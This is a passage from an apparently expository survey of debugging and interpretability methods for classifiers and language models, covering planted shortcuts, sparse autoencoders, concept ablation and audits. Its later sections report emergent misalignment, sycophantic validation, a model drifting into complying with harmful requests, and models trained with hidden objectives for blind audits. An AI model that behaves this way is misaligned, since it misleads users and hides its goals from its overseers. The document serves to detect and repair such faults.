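Planted associations can also be weak. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features, each appearing in 10% of the training examples in one class and 20% in the other. They trained pairs of classifiers that did equally well on validation data but differed by at least five points on test data that lacked the association. A simulated user who distrusted the artificial features picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words one at a time.

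The objection that planted bugs are too easy to find casts doubt on successes more than on failures, because if people overlook a crude artifact, there is little reason to expect them to find a subtle one. The objection that planted bugs are strange is harder to dismiss, because a network may treat an invented token differently from ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues tried to reduce this risk for the two-token shortcuts by also putting one of the tokens into ordinary training texts without changing those texts' labels.

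The main argument for planting bugs is that researchers can count the ones people miss. If someone suspects that a classifier relies on the name "Keith", an intervention can show whether it does, but not how many other artifacts nobody thought of. Even with planted bugs, researchers don't have a complete list of the model's bugs, because it keeps its natural ones too. In the study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, for example, a student could have correctly reported that the model relied on numerical ratings and received no credit, because the planted artifact was something else. Researchers have since applied the same idea to large language models by training them to have hidden objectives.

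### Searching for natural shortcuts

*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) automates part of the search. It collects phrases that are common in the training data and tend to go with one of the model's predictions, then places each phrase in texts that otherwise leave the model undecided. If the prediction stays the same across these texts, the phrase must be causing it. One model, for example, predicted that a review was negative whenever the review contained "because he's". On the MultiRC dataset, the method found every shortcut that the researchers had planted.

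*UNMASK*, from August 2026, extends the search from phrases to any pattern that fits in a line of code, and tests natural shortcuts instead of planted ones. It has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as code that returns true or false, for example whether two sentences share more than half their words.
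2. A program runs the code on 5,000 training texts. It keeps patterns that go with a label more often than chance would explain, both in one part of the data and in another part set aside for checking.
3. The program looks at texts that have the pattern but a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often there than on texts without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last step.
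4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the answer still holds.

The effect of the pattern is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)\bigr],$$

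where $x_j$ is an original text and $x'_j$ is its rewritten version. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than three percentage points and chance is an unlikely explanation.

For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o made 625 suggestions, which the first two steps reduced to ten. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Removing shared words lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points.

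The remaining pattern had the strongest link to its label. If the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high. The test did not show that either model relied on this pattern, and the paper presents that result as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The claim is true in general, but this example is weak support because the test had only 27 text pairs and the average drop of 7.4 points was close to the drop for negation. The paper puts the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at 34%.

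The same patterns can guide a repair. On sentence pairs whose shared words are misleading, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on the standard test fell by at most 1.2 points. In the toxic comment test, comments were grouped by label and by the identity they mention, and accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work that needed hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%, and repairs based on a simpler search for single words, with the same statistical screening, reached 68.2%.

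### What a person still has to judge

No statistical test can decide whether a pattern is a shortcut or a good reason. For toxic comments, all ten patterns passed. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points. But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, unlike a mention of someone's religion, which also passed. DISCO has the same limitation, since "the best movie" would count as a cause of positive predictions. Zhang and colleagues leave people to judge which causes are wrong.

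UNMASK tested 13 patterns on film reviews, such as the words "excellent" and "terrible", and none passed. The paper takes this as a sign that the method can leave legitimate reasons alone. But the result may be due to how GPT-4o rewrites the reviews. To keep a review negative without "terrible", GPT-4o has to express the same opinion in other words, and the classifier can rely on those.

Someone also has to check the rewritten texts. A reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 no longer contained the pattern. Rewriting can also change other things, and when a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o normally removes them together, so the measured effect may exaggerate the importance of each. People have to find patterns that don't fit in a line of code, such as topic or style, in some other way.

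Finally, a repair may reduce one kind of error but increase another. With one repair method, accuracy on the worst group of comments was 66.0% using UNMASK's patterns, compared with 69.3% using a simple list of single words. The classifier was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned one or more of eight identities, such as Muslim or Black, but less accurate on toxic comments that mentioned them. A developer would have to decide whether it is worse to flag harmless comments about these groups or to miss abuse aimed at them.

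## Removing unwanted features inside language models

A classifier that guesses professions from biographies can pick up gender from many words at once, so removing single words does little. FIND let people switch off internal features, but some of those features mixed gender with profession. Researchers now try to separate such patterns with a sparse autoencoder before removing the unwanted ones.

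### Separating patterns that share a unit

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit in the layer. In an invented layer with two units, text about women adds a multiple of $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the activations, and text about nursing adds a multiple of $(1, 0)$.

| Text | Strength of "woman" | Strength of "nursing" | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
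|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a woman | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| About nursing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| About a woman who is a nurse | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Unit 1 has the value 3 for both of the first two texts, so its value alone doesn't show which pattern is present. Switching it off for the third text would damage both patterns. But subtracting $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$ from that text's activations leaves $(3, 0)$, the activations of a text about nursing.

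A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from a model's activations, without any labels. For activations $x$ it computes

$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The list $h$ contains the strength of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. Training minimises

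$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert h_i \rvert.$$

The first term makes the sum match the original activations, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. An autoencoder usually has far more features than the layer has units, so many different sums would match equally well, and the second term favours those with only a few features. People can then label a feature by reading texts in which it is strong.

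This training objective does not refer to human concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, point out that without further assumptions a feature may mix several concepts. The match is also imperfect, so the features leave out some of what the model computes, and nobody can label that part.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

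In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to repair a classifier with a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so either profession or gender could predict the labels. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

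1. **Train the classifier.** The researchers averaged the activations from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, over each biography. They trained a linear classifier on these averages and left the language model unchanged.
2. **Rank the features.** A program estimated how much worse the classifier would do without each feature. It kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
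3. **Judge the features.** The researchers read passages from a general text collection that activated each feature most strongly. They also looked at which words became more or less likely when the feature was off. They marked 55 features as irrelevant to profession.
4. **Ablate them.** The program set those 55 features to zero wherever they occurred.
5. **Retrain.** The researchers trained the linear classifier again on the same biased biographies, with the 55 features still off.

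The ranking uses the idea behind integrated gradients. Let $m$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and let $a$ be the strength of a feature. The effect of removing the feature is

$$m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \approx (0 - a) \cdot \bar{g},$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of $m$ at ten points between zero and $a$. If $a$ is 2 and $\bar{g}$ is −0.5, removing the feature should raise $m$ by 1, which divides the probability of the correct label by about 2.7. The program adds up these effects over all the words in a biography and then averages them over biographies.

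One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers removed it. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

In the table, gender accuracy is how often the prediction matches the person's gender if "nurse" counts as a guess of "female". A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Profession, worst of the four groups (%) |
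|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Judged by closeness to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT, 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 units ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

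Ablation alone removed most of the dependence on gender. The newsgroup classifier had started relying on authors' names after the headers were removed, but here retraining on biased data did not restore the dependence on gender, presumably because the remaining activations contained little information about it. The keyword classifier, whose only inputs are measures of how close a biography is to words such as "hospital" and "professor", also did fairly well.

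Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with ordinary units but could interpret almost none of them, so they gave up. In a separate test, machine-learning researchers rated the most influential features and units from 0 to 100 for how understandable they were. The features averaged 81.5 and the units 36.0.

Ablating the 55 features that people chose gave the same profession accuracy as ablating 55 chosen with the help of gender labels, and a better result for the worst-performing group. But Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves and don't report how many of them took part. They also knew that gender was the problem, because they had built the bias into the data. The results show that people can recognise gender features when they expect them, but not that someone without this knowledge would have chosen the same 55.

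Later work improved the method on the same task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for a subject area and raised profession accuracy by 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (June 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which selects the features differently. It roughly matched SHIFT on three language models while using fewer features and much less computing time.

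### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the biographies are too easy a test. Its experiment removed gender-related words from the biased training data and used a classifier based only on embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the language model processes its context. The classifier got 92.7% of the balanced test data right, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on balanced data. These figures come from a single run, and the approach worked less well with Pythia's embeddings. Still, they suggest that gender is mostly visible in individual words here, so the biographies are a poor test of whether internal features can help fix faults that individual words don't reveal.

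SHIFT might still have one advantage over deleting gendered words, which requires someone to suspect gender already: its list of influential features could reveal a problem nobody had thought of. The biographies experiment can't confirm this, because the judges did suspect gender.

Some repairs are harder to imitate by deleting words. A developer may want a model to stop associating professions with race or gender but still recognise which groups a name is common in. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026), Shan and Mueller tried this on Gemma-2-9B, which is much larger than Pythia-70M. Ablating features chosen by attribution reduced stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names.

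### Replacing the person with a program

Testing an autoencoder with SHIFT takes hours of human reading. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure so that researchers could compare many autoencoders. They score each one by

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

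where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. With the figures from the original SHIFT experiment,

$$S = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = 0.86,$$

so ablation achieved 86% of the possible improvement. Retraining raises the score to 1.00, and ablating 55 units gives only 0.44. The score can hide important differences, though. Choosing features with gender labels also scores 0.86, although accuracy in the worst group was 13 points lower than when people chose.

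Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they gave the model five passages that activated the feature most and five words that the feature made more likely. The model then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to gender and to profession.

The researchers checked these ratings by labelling 60 examples by hand. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, these values correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of the features. This agreement is moderate and probably overestimated, because the researchers had revised Claude's instructions after looking at examples where the ratings differed. Claude also tended to miss features related to a concept, so the researchers counted even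 a rating of 1 as related.

The judge made little difference to the ranking of autoencoders, as scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81. A faster version of the test skips the judge and picks the features that most affect a classifier trained to predict gender. This version is convenient for comparing autoencoders, but it requires gender labels, so it no longer tests whether anyone could discover the bias.

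*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) runs eight tests on over 200 autoencoders, including an automated test of how well unwanted correlations can be removed. This test ablates between 5 and 500 features, and the main results use 20, few enough for a person to realistically inspect. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together, performed best. Most other designs got worse at removing unwanted correlations as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features.

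Researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split one broad feature into many narrow ones. A developer who removes a feature for female pronouns might therefore leave separate features for women's names and family roles in place. A narrow feature can also take over part of a broader one. For example, a feature for words starting with S may respond to 95% of them and skip the rest for no obvious reason. Someone who reads only the passages where the feature is active would not notice the skipped words.

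The autoencoders that reproduced activations most accurately were often not the best at removing correlations. The Matryoshka design's advantage also disappeared on the smaller model Pythia-160M, so the choice of model can change which autoencoder looks best.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) applied this test to a method for making features more consistent. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different features, so two teams inspecting the same model could work from different lists. The method made the features more consistent and improved the removal of correlations on Pythia. On Gemma, removal was slightly worse when few features were active at a time and better when more were.

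### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features after a classifier has learned to use them. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, instead remove unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a language model to a task. The method, CAFT, starts from directions that represent those concepts. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces the activations $x$ with

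$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v.$$

The model can't use anything along $v$ to do better in training, so it has to learn to solve the task in another way.

In the two-unit example, $v$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activations of the text about a woman change from $(3, 4)$ to $(0, 0)$. The activations of the text about nursing change from $(3, 0)$ to $(1.92, -1.44)$, which reduces their length from 3 to 2.4. Blocking $v$ removes gender, but it also removes a fifth of the strength of the nursing signal because the two directions overlap. Blocking a direction can therefore weaken related concepts that the task needs.

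One of the three tasks was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced such answers tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was trained on. It also made models rely less on misleading clues that were present in every training example.

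An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), used features from sparse autoencoders as the directions. On a gender-bias task, the method removed the unwanted correlation completely. It also succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of a task in which each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions and the model had to learn which one to answer.

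If developers know what is wrong, adding better training examples may be simpler. Casademunt and colleagues argue that this isn't always possible. For instance, a model may behave well in tests and badly only after release, so developers can't see beforehand what the new examples should correct. CAFT needs no examples of the bad behaviour, but someone still has to recognise the concept behind it.

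### A text detector that people can inspect

Schools, conferences and employers use programs that guess whether AI wrote a text, but the most accurate ones give no reasons. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Dugan, McDougall and colleagues built a detector whose decisions people can trace to features with written descriptions.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders on four layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features per layer. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, described each feature in at most 20 words, then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 texts. The researchers discarded features for which the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.7 or lower. They trained a linear classifier on the rest, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. They aimed for 30 to 100 features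 to contribute to a typical decision, few enough for someone to read.

The researchers tried three versions. The first used existing autoencoders for the original Gemma. For the second, they trained the autoencoders further on texts from the detection task. For the third, they first fine-tuned Gemma itself as a detector. The table compares these with the fine-tuned Gemma on its own and with a classifier based on grammar, punctuation and similar features.

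| Detector | F1, same source (%) | F1, COLING test (%) | F1, RAID (%) | AI texts caught, COLING test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma alone | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 53.2 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 33.6 |
| Features of original Gemma | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 | 61.3 |
| Same, autoencoders trained further | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.2 |
| Features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 | 49.1 |

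The COLING test and RAID are collections of texts from outside the training data. The last column is the share of AI texts a detector flags when it wrongly flags 5% of human-written texts.

Fine-tuning Gemma gave the best results on familiar texts but poor ones on the COLING test, and the features of the fine-tuned model had the same weakness. The fine-tuned model had probably learned artifacts of its training data. The features of the original model transferred better, although the subject matter of the test was not entirely unfamiliar, since the training and test data both include scientific papers and Wikipedia text.

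The researchers became suspicious because every detector they trained was almost perfect on academic peer reviews. The feature descriptions showed why the detectors did so well. One of the strongest signs of GPT-4o was a double colon after a bold section heading, which occurred in 54,293 of its reviews and 11 human ones. An opening square bracket was a sign of Llama, occurring in 22,541 of its reviews and 7 human ones. The word "see", used to refer to another part of the text, was a sign of a human reviewer.

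These cues may not be bugs. Unusual formatting is useful evidence if a model uses it everywhere, but if it comes from the instructions used to produce this dataset, the detector will fail elsewhere. Dugan and colleagues leave the choice to whoever operates the detector. Their audit identifies the formatting cues but doesn't test whether removing them would make the detector more reliable.

In the interface, a user pastes in a text and sees the verdict next to a list of the features that influenced it most. Each entry gives the feature's description, how well that description predicted the feature's behaviour, how much the feature contributed to the verdict, and how often it occurred in human and AI training texts. The program highlights the words that activated each feature, and pointing at an entry hides the highlights for the others. The user can also set how accurate a description must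 be for the detector to use the feature. The experiments don't show whether teachers or editors would make better decisions with this interface.

The researchers checked whether the descriptions matched what the detector used by asking Gemini to rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. They then compared the change in the verdict with the feature's calculated importance. The correlations were 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on general texts. The correlations on general texts were weaker partly because some features are for things like full stops, which are hard to remove by rewriting.

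Descriptions can also be too broad. A feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello", but if the sample texts contain no other "Tom", Gemini will describe it as a feature for the name. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were almost exact and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Someone who removed a feature based on such a description could misjudge the effect of removing it.

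### Comparisons with simpler methods

All these methods take considerable effort, and in 2025 several results suggested that simpler ones often work as well. The usual comparison is with a linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations without an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes trained on autoencoder features sometimes beat ordinary probes on individual datasets, but not consistently, and that adding them to a set of ordinary probes didn't reliably help. The features initially looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without an autoencoder found similar problems.

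At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The linear probes did better and took little compute, and the team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge in *SAEBench* that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of their tests.

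A linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept it detects. Developers can collect these for harmful intent because they already know they want to find it, but someone debugging a model often doesn't know which concept is causing the problem. Dugan and colleagues accept that autoencoder features are no more accurate than linear probes, but argue that the main benefit of these features is interpretability. This is a reasonable response to the accuracy results, but a weaker one to the finding that simple methods could also expose spurious correlations.

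The text detector's features transferred better than the fine-tuned Gemma, but this doesn't show that the autoencoder improved transfer, because the researchers didn't compare the features with a linear probe on the original Gemma's activations. The advantage may come from the activations, with the autoencoder adding only the descriptions.

Some critics expect better autoencoders to help. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* calls its updated results "substantially more negative" than earlier ones, but still considers it reasonable to work on more ambitious versions. A newer paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about existing designs. It used artificial activations built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation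 in the activations. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations closely without finding the features the model uses.

By late 2026, researchers still used sparse autoencoders but had not shown that people repair models better with them than with simpler tools. The strongest case for using them is when nobody knows what to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for example, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used them to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Some audits of large language models also use their features to look for hidden objectives.

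## Audits and field reports on large language models

A classifier picks one of a few labels, so someone debugging it can ask why it labeled a post atheism rather than Christianity. A large language model writes free text, so the debugger has to choose which part of a response to explain and what would count as a different response. The same prompt can also produce different text each time. Researchers often deal with this by turning the fault into a yes-or-no question, running the prompt many times and counting the responses that contain the fault. If 26 of 30 do, the rate is 87%, and the debugger can test whether a change lowers it.

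People who build products on another company's model often can't access its weights or training data, so they can only edit the prompt. A better prompt can fix the product without changing the model. These developers can also ask the model to explain itself, which nobody could do with the newsgroup classifier.

### Data scientists and their tools

Professionals were misreading explanations before large language models became common. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. Five of them used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model, which is simple enough to chart each feature's effect exactly. The researchers had built six common problems into the data and the questions.

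| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set the age of some high earners to the average, 38 | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different names | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 |
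| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four wide ranges | 3 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One chart exposed a fault by showing that being 38 seemed to raise income more than any other age. A participant saw this and could not say why, but concluded that it made sense. Other participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

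Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model ready for use. The participants worked with tables rather than text. Everyone had a tool, so the study can't show whether they would have done better without one.

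### Finding a mistake in a prompt

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who write prompts. The user runs a prompt, clicks on part of the response, and sees the preceding text shaded according to how much it influenced that part. The user can then edit the prompt and immediately see the new response and its shading. The tool calculates the shading from gradients, which are quick to compute but require access to the model's weights, so it works with open models such as Gemma and Llama 2 but not with a model that users can reach only through a company's website.

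In the main example, a developer uses a prompt with three worked examples to ask Gemma whether a diner would like a dish. Gemma tells someone who can't eat eggs that a quiche is worth trying, so the developer clicks on that recommendation. One of the strongly shaded lines, from a worked example about onion soup, correctly says that the soup contains onions, which the diner dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copy-and-paste error. The developer corrects the example and runs the test again.

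The shading pointed to the line before the mistake, so the developer still had to read on and recognise what was wrong. The prompt had only three short examples, so rereading all of it might have been just as quick. The tool should save more time on long prompts. Scores for single words are hard to take in there, so the tool can add them up within each sentence or paragraph, although this favours long passages. Twenty words that score 0.02 each total 0.4, more than the 0.3 from two words that score 0.15 each. Tenney and colleagues did not find this a major problem, but they had tried only a few cases.

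In another example, the developer does not manage to fix the bug. Gemma sets up a school mathematics problem with the right numbers but gets the calculation wrong. The shading is spread evenly over all the earlier answers, so the developer suspects that the calculation notes in the prompt are a distraction and removes them. The shading then concentrates on the right numbers, but the result is still wrong. The developer concludes that the model is bad at arithmetic and may need a calculator. An edit can make the explanation more plausible without improving the answer, so a developer should check both after each edit.

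These examples illustrate how developers might use the tool. They don't compare developers who have it with developers who don't.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives users more control over which parts of a text get a score. The paper describes a user who wants to know why GPT-4o mini did not recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer doesn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences show roughly where these facts are. The user then selects phrases such as "signature and only dish" and gets a separate score for each, which confirms that the model used the right facts.

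The tool doesn't need access to the model's weights. It removes different combinations of phrases, runs the model ten times for each combination, and records the share of answers that contain "no". It then uses these shares to estimate a Shapley value for each phrase, based on only a sample of the possible combinations. Each share is also approximate, because a true rate of 50% can easily come out as 30% or 70% in ten responses.

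People who choose the phrases themselves may mark only the reasons they expect. To guard against this, CafGa removes the phrases in order of their scores and shows how quickly the answer changes. In the restaurant example, this measure of faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.96 when the user switched from sentences to phrases.

Ten people, six of whom had worked with machine learning, used CafGa to build explanations for five kinds of task. Four experts then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods. They found the human-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, and those from the automatic methods most helpful in 28% and 8%. People seem to be good at dividing a text into meaningful parts, but the study measured preference, and nobody in it had to find or fix a fault.

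### What non-experts learn from looking inside

A written summary might help someone who cannot read a chart of a model's internal workings. *ELIA* provides one by having a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describe the results of three kinds of analysis. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested it with 18 computer science students. Those with the least experience of language models answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, and those with the most answered all of them correctly.

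Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the summaries helped close the gap between beginners and experts. The evidence is weak, because nobody took the test without the summaries and the questions may have been easy. The students found the attribution heatmap the hardest display to use, although it resembles the word scores in many debugging tools.

The summaries also contained mistakes. ELIA checks their statements against the data behind each chart. For the attribution charts, it confirmed 181 of 204 statements, or 89%. This check can't detect whether the chart itself misrepresents the model.

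*PatchLens* lets people experiment on a model's internal state. In the standard example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user takes the activations from one point in a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower and drags them into the Colosseum sentence. The model now answers "Paris", so those activations carried information that the answer depended on. In a study of 61 people without a background in AI, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared *PatchLens* with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built.

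| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt of their own | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

The difference in knowledge between the PatchLens and Transformer Explainer groups could be due to chance, though Transformer Explainer could still have a sizeable advantage. PatchLens clearly got more people to try things out, but its users answered fewer questions correctly while rating their understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did. A debugger who is too confident in one experiment might stop looking too soon.

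In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, Lincroft and colleagues found that the students could ask good questions and write single prompts, but struggled to design a series of experiments. One student looked for gender stereotypes by giving a model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This was a reasonable lead, but one experiment wasn't enough for a conclusion about the model in general, and the student did not know how to reach one.

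### Developers tracing faults to their source

Developers with full access to a model can look for the internal features behind a behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI did this for two models in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). One had developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

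In earlier work, Wang and colleagues had looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. That method needs a version of the model from before the fault appeared, and the features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause it. The newer method needs only the faulty model and some prompts that lead to both good and bad responses. For feature $i$ at word $t$ of the prompt, it computes

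$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr).$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activations at that word, and $\bar{a}$ is their average over many prompts. $g_t$ is the gradient, with respect to the activations, of the loss on a given response, which is the negative logarithm of the response's probability. Suppose that for a bad response the gradient along a feature is −0.2 and the feature is 3 above its average. Then $\delta$ is 0.6, so resetting the feature to its average should divide the response's probability by about $e^{0.6}$, or 1.8. If $\delta$ is only 0.1 for a good response to the same prompt, the difference of 0.5 suggests that the feature raises the probability of the bad response more than that of the good one.

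The researchers averaged these differences over 35 pairs of responses for the first fault and 148 for the second. They kept the 100 features with the largest differences, out of about two million. They then strengthened or weakened each one while the model wrote, and GPT-5 graded the results. These 100 included more features that affected the behaviour than the 100 the older method selected.

Of the features tested, the same one had the largest effect on both faults, raising harmful answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It responded to emotionally charged political writing, and strengthening it made a normal model's text provocative and aggressive. Someone reading the two sets of bad responses would probably not have guessed that they shared a cause.

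Dupre la Tour and Mossing used these changes to test the diagnosis and did not present a repaired model. Repairing the first kind of fault may not require the diagnosis, since Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

Anthropic traced a bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to the training data. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated this during the model's pre-release audit. Their method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns the activations $h$ at a given word into a written description, and the other turns the description back into activations $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$,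 so the description has to preserve information about the activations.

In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore examined the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with responses in the original language. Unlike the newsgroup posts, each mismatched pair was a mistake that developers could correct or remove.

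The descriptions are unreliable in detail. One may get a text's subject right but name a king the text never mentions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words. The training doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which the training started with implausible descriptions. The resulting system reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The Russian diagnosis is convincing because the researchers who made it also changed the prompt and found the faulty data.

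Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a case in which the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The change occurred during direct preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour some responses over others. Researchers used probes on the model's activations to find the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

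### AI agents as auditors

An auditor starts without a known fault and has to find out whether the model has one. To test auditing methods, researchers train a model to have a secret fault, much as they plant shortcuts in classifiers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created one such model for teams of people to audit blind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents, which were better at finding the root of its behaviour when they had the written descriptions of its activations.

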